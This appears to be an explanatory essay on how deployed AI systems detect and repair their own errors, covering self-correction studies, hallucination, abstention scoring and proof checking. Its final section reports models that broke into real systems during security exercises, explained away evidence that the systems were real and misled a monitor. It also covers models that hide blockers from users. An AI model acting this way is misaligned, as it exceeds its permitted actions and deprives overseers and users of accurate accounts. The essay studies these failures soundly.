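Their proposal also requires agents that keep learning while people use them. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* explains that today's networks do this poorly because new information tends to overwrite what they learned before. Sutton has designed an agent called Oak that would learn everything from experience, but he says it won't be achievable until somebody solves this problem.

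## Can a deployed AI system find and correct its own mistakes?

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn from a new mistake. The deployed system can still correct the mistake if something in it reveals the error in time. For example, a model that keeps naming Helen Marsh as mayor after her resignation could get the answer right by searching the town's website, though having a search tool doesn't guarantee that it will.

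Reynolds assesses the deployed system rather than the model alone, and includes any people who can still affect the answer. The system therefore includes a reviewer who reads a draft before it goes out, but not a scientist who never sees the draft, even if they could refute it. Without this limit, every chatbot would get credit for all of human science.

### Five things a correction needs

Suppose an online shop asks a model to write a program that calculates delivery charges. Delivery costs £4 but is free for orders of £50 or more. The model writes "more than £50" by mistake, so the program charges £4 on an order of exactly £50. On Reynolds's account, the system can correct such errors only if it meets five conditions:

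1. It needs access to the target, which here is the shop's actual rule. If the shop raised the limit to £60 this morning and the system has only yesterday's price list, nothing in it can show that the program is out of date.
2. It has to detect the error. Tests with orders of £20 and £80 will pass, and only a test with an order of £50 will fail.
3. The check has to be independent enough of the original error. If the model misread the rule and also wrote the test, the test will expect a £4 charge on a £50 order, and the faulty program will pass.
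4. It has to attribute the error to something specific. "Expected £0 for a £50 order but got £4" helps much more than "test failed".
5. It has to make a change that fixes the error in time, before the shop overcharges anyone. Deleting the failing test doesn't count.

All five conditions have to hold along the same path. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the readings drift, but the staff always ignore its alerts. The first four conditions hold, yet no one ever corrects the readings. Since the staff are part of the system, the system cannot correct itself, however good the monitor is.

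Each condition is also a matter of degree, and Reynolds doesn't combine them into a single score. A second model might review the shop's program more independently than the first, but give vaguer comments. Neither arrangement is better in general.

A system that rarely corrects itself may just rarely be wrong. Reynolds therefore proposes measuring both how often a system repairs its errors and how often it interferes with something that was right. Suppose a checker repairs 80% of errors but spoils 2% of correct answers. If a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, the checker reduces the total to 38. If a better model makes only 10, the same checker repairs 8 but introduces about 20 new ones, raising the total to about 22.

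A correction may also be short-lived. If a user points out a mistake in an ordinary chat, the model may avoid it for the rest of the conversation but will repeat it with the next user. A stored memory can make the correction last longer if it is loaded into later conversations.

### Which additions help with which mistakes?

Reynolds predicts that an addition to a system will help mainly with tasks that need what it supplies:

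| Addition | Where it should help most | What it should leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Recent or obscure facts that somebody has recorded | Questions that need a new observation or experiment |
| Calculators, databases and running code | Calculations, and programs the model can test and revise | Choosing the wrong tool, stale data and incomplete tests |
| Images or sound | Recognising what is present | Precise measurement |
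| Comparing several of the model's own answers | Inconsistent reasoning | Errors that all the answers share |
| Training on people's ratings | Conversation | Facts that the raters didn't check |
| Expert review or practical results | Errors that show up quickly and clearly | Errors that reviewers rarely look for |

Document search should be particularly good at preventing invented quotations and references. A model trained on text retains the general style of legal writing, for example, better than the exact wording and number of each case, so without search it can produce a normal-looking citation to a case that does not exist.

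But a search can fail to supply the needed fact. The index may be out of date, or the tool may return half a document or a passage with similar wording about something else. Reynolds calls such retrieval "decorative" because the system appears to have consulted a record, but the relevant information never reached the answer.

The medical experiment described earlier would test whether records and measurements help with different questions. Reynolds also proposes comparing two checkers, one developed from the same model as the system it checks and one trained separately. Both would have the same information and be equally accurate on their own. The separately trained checker should be more useful if it repeats fewer of the system's errors. A third test would compare a saved copy of a record with a live connection to it, before and after somebody updates the record.

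A simpler theory, that systems improve when they get more of the information a task requires, can make some of the same predictions. Guidelines and thermometer readings provide different kinds of medical information, so they should help with different questions, as Reynolds predicts. Reynolds accepts this, and also accepts that the test with the saved copy wouldn't distinguish between the two theories.

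The theories disagree when two systems have the same information but one ignores its alarms. Defenders of the simpler theory could answer that only *usable* information counts. Reynolds replies that this measure merely summarises how well the whole system works and doesn't identify what to repair. To settle the dispute fairly, both sides would need to fix their definitions in advance and then predict the results of new combinations of tools and tasks. If the simpler theory did as well, Reynolds could no longer claim that the rival theory predicts anything extra.

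Reynolds proposes these experiments but doesn't report results on real AI systems. The only data are simulated, to test whether the planned analysis would work. In one simulated world, the five conditions matter because Reynolds built it that way. In another, they help predict which errors a system will repair but don't help anyone choose a better intervention. A system can't respond to a fact that never reaches it, and this basic point doesn't depend on the experiments. The table of predictions still needs them, although other researchers have tested some of the conditions separately.

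### Correcting an answer without outside help

Everything needed to check an arithmetic answer is in the question, so Reynolds goes too far, at least for arithmetic, in writing that a model trained on arithmetic with a checker "still can't tell you whether today's figure is right". Suppose a model without a calculator writes that 47 × 86 = 4,032. Dividing 47 by 9 leaves a remainder of 2, and dividing 86 by 9 leaves 5. Since 2 × 5 is 10, the right answer must leave a remainder of 1, but 4,032 leaves 0. The model can find its mistake this way without any new information, though it would need new information to know this morning's share price.

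In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers without outside feedback. The models improved most on logic puzzles called SAT problems, in which they had to set each variable to true or false so that every rule on a list held. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only means going through the rules. Reconsidering removed about two thirds of the errors on average.

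The results for one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, show how much the task matters. The middle columns give shares of all the questions:

| Test | Accuracy before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT problems | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (BBEH) | 35.0% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 34.5% |

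On the multiple-choice reasoning test, the model replaced more than a third of its right answers with wrong ones. Its accuracy hardly changed because it also corrected nearly as many wrong answers. A developer who counted only the corrections would think the second attempt was very useful.

Models can also overlook their own mistakes even when they can recognise them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes research by Tsui in which 14 open models corrected errors in text from elsewhere but missed identical errors in their own output an average of 64.5% of the time.

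In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a false statement such as 5 × 16 = 96 into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other trials, they also repeated the statement word for word, labelled as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. In maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when it also appeared as a stored memory. The most effective of these labels raised the rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, by between 23 and 93 percentage points.

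The models could evidently recognise many of these errors, but they missed them in their own earlier statements because they didn't question those statements. Chen and colleagues counted only explicit corrections, though, and models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false statement. The experiment therefore doesn't show that changing the label makes final answers more accurate. Explicit corrections still matter to anyone who reads the reasoning or passes it to another program, because without them the false statement stands uncorrected.

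*Cross-Context Review* recommends a simple remedy, which is to give the work to a fresh copy of the model as though somebody else had written it. This may help with errors the model can recognise. It won't help with the change in the shop's delivery rule, because the fresh copy hasn't seen the new rule either.

Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates noticing an error, locating it and fixing it, and finds that two weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. This is plausible, since a strong model has already got the easy questions right, but the paper tested only a few old models.

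### Does accurate feedback lead to a repair?

Even perfect feedback doesn't help a system that can't act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check exactly, such as a set word count and required phrases. After each draft, the program reported everything that was still wrong, for example that the draft had 93 words, 7 short of the required 100. Each model could revise its draft up to eight times.

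This arrangement supplied access, detection, independence and attribution, so it mainly tested whether the models could make the right change. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The quality of the first drafts doesn't fully explain the differences. Starting from the same drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B got 84.6% right, while Qwen3 14B got only 15.8% right. One larger model typically left the word count unchanged whether the program's instruction was to remove ten words or add twenty. Unsuccessful models often returned to a draft the program had already rejected.

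The best models' scores show that these failures aren't inevitable. But an instruction to add seven words is unusually clear. When a doctor tells a system that its diagnosis doesn't fit the patient's symptoms, the system has much more to work out, and success at the writing tasks is weak evidence that it would find the right diagnosis.

### Does a model know when it doesn't know?

A system that can't correct an answer can still avoid giving a wrong one by answering "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

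Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to produce text like the text it has read. The model can learn that birthdays are dates, but it can't use patterns to work out a particular person's birthday if it has never seen it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model that has completed only this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others are missing, much as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many more.

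This result doesn't mean that every model must hallucinate, since a model that always said "I don't know" would never give a false birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to remove the guessing because developers try to do well on benchmarks that reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right had a higher expected score.

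They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

*t* / (1 − *t*)

points. At 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. One that is 70% sure would expect to lose 0.2 points and should abstain.

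*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of factual knowledge that also penalises wrong answers. A newer version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. The published scores make it possible to work out roughly how two leading models did, and how they would have scored under other penalties:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
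|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partial answer or none | 10% | 37% |
| Score with no penalty for wrong answers | 68 | 59 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 2 | 45 |

Fable knew more of the answers, but when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about 70% of the time instead of abstaining. Carbon did so only 11% of the time, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, only 4%. Fable might have abstained more often if it had known that it would lose 3 points for each wrong answer, so the last row shows the effect of its usual behavior rather than the best it could do. Fable may be the better choice for someone who will check every answer, but someone who will act on the answers without checking them has good reason to prefer Carbon.

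Models can learn to abstain. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is correct. A model can base its decision to abstain on that information, and a system could also use it to decide when to search.

Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that found that searching reduces hallucinations, but warn that it doesn't eliminate them. If the search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess. Some errors also don't come from missing records and can be avoided without searching documents. One model without search repeatedly said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, while a related model that reasoned step by step spelled the word out and found only one.

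### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics can meet all five conditions when a computer checks the proofs. AI systems such as AlphaProof already write proofs that a computer can check.

In a proof language such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A program then checks that every step follows from the definitions, basic assumptions and theorems already proved. If a step fails, the program reports where, and the model can try again. The check doesn't depend on the model's habits of thought or on how confident it sounds. Few other kinds of work have a check this strong and this fast.

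A sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus, can look like a detail and still ruin a long argument. A proof checker will reject a step that depends on one, but when a proof is written only in mathematical prose, readers have to find such errors themselves.

A proof checker can verify that a formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Suppose somebody asks for two different positive whole numbers *a* and *b* such that *a*² − *b*² = 0. In ordinary mathematics, none exist. But when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it gives 0 if the true result would be negative. So if the question is written with natural numbers, Lean will accept a correct proof that *a* = 3 and *b* = 5 work, because 9 − 25 evaluates to 0, even though these numbers don't solve the original problem.

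Readers therefore still have to study the formal statement, its definitions and any extra assumptions. This usually takes far less time than checking the whole proof, and Lean can list the basic assumptions behind a theorem, which exposes any step left unproved. But if the same model translated the question into Lean and wrote the proof, it may have misunderstood the question both times. Lean checks the proof independently of the model, but the translation has not been independently checked.

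Formal checking has a similar limit in physical work. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, imagines a warehouse robot that learned in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. A program might prove the shortcut safe according to the robot's model of the warehouse, but the model doesn't include the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that robots keep comparing their models with what they observe, and treat routes they have rarely visited as unverified. This would address changes that happen after a robot has learned its model, such as somebody oiling a sticky door, but it is a research plan without results.

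### When the evidence arrives but doesn't help

A model can receive the evidence it needs and explain it away. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They saw many signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic concluded that they tended to disregard or misread these signs in ways that let them carry on with the task.

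The signs don't seem to have been too obscure. In the most serious case, Anthropic showed the same outputs, without the earlier context, to fresh copies of the model, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. When the researchers made the evidence clearer in other reruns, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Access to the facts wasn't enough, because noticing them had too little effect on the model's behavior.

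The same reasoning could also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested one that reads a model's reasoning after the model has acted, and found that it would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The monitor was a separate program, but it relied on the model's own account of the facts. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

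Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's statements alone.

A model can also find a problem and fail to report it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

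If a model can't open last month's sales figures and writes the report without them or any mention of the gap, only the model has the information needed to catch the problem. The manager could have found the file in a minute if told. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that trustworthy AI agents need good epistemic conduct as well as competence, and here competence alone doesn't protect the person relying on the work.

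Better instructions may help, but the manager still has to rely on the model's account of its own work. The computer that failed to open the file can record the failure automatically. If the system shows that record to the manager along with the report, the manager will learn about the missing figures whether or not the model mentions them.
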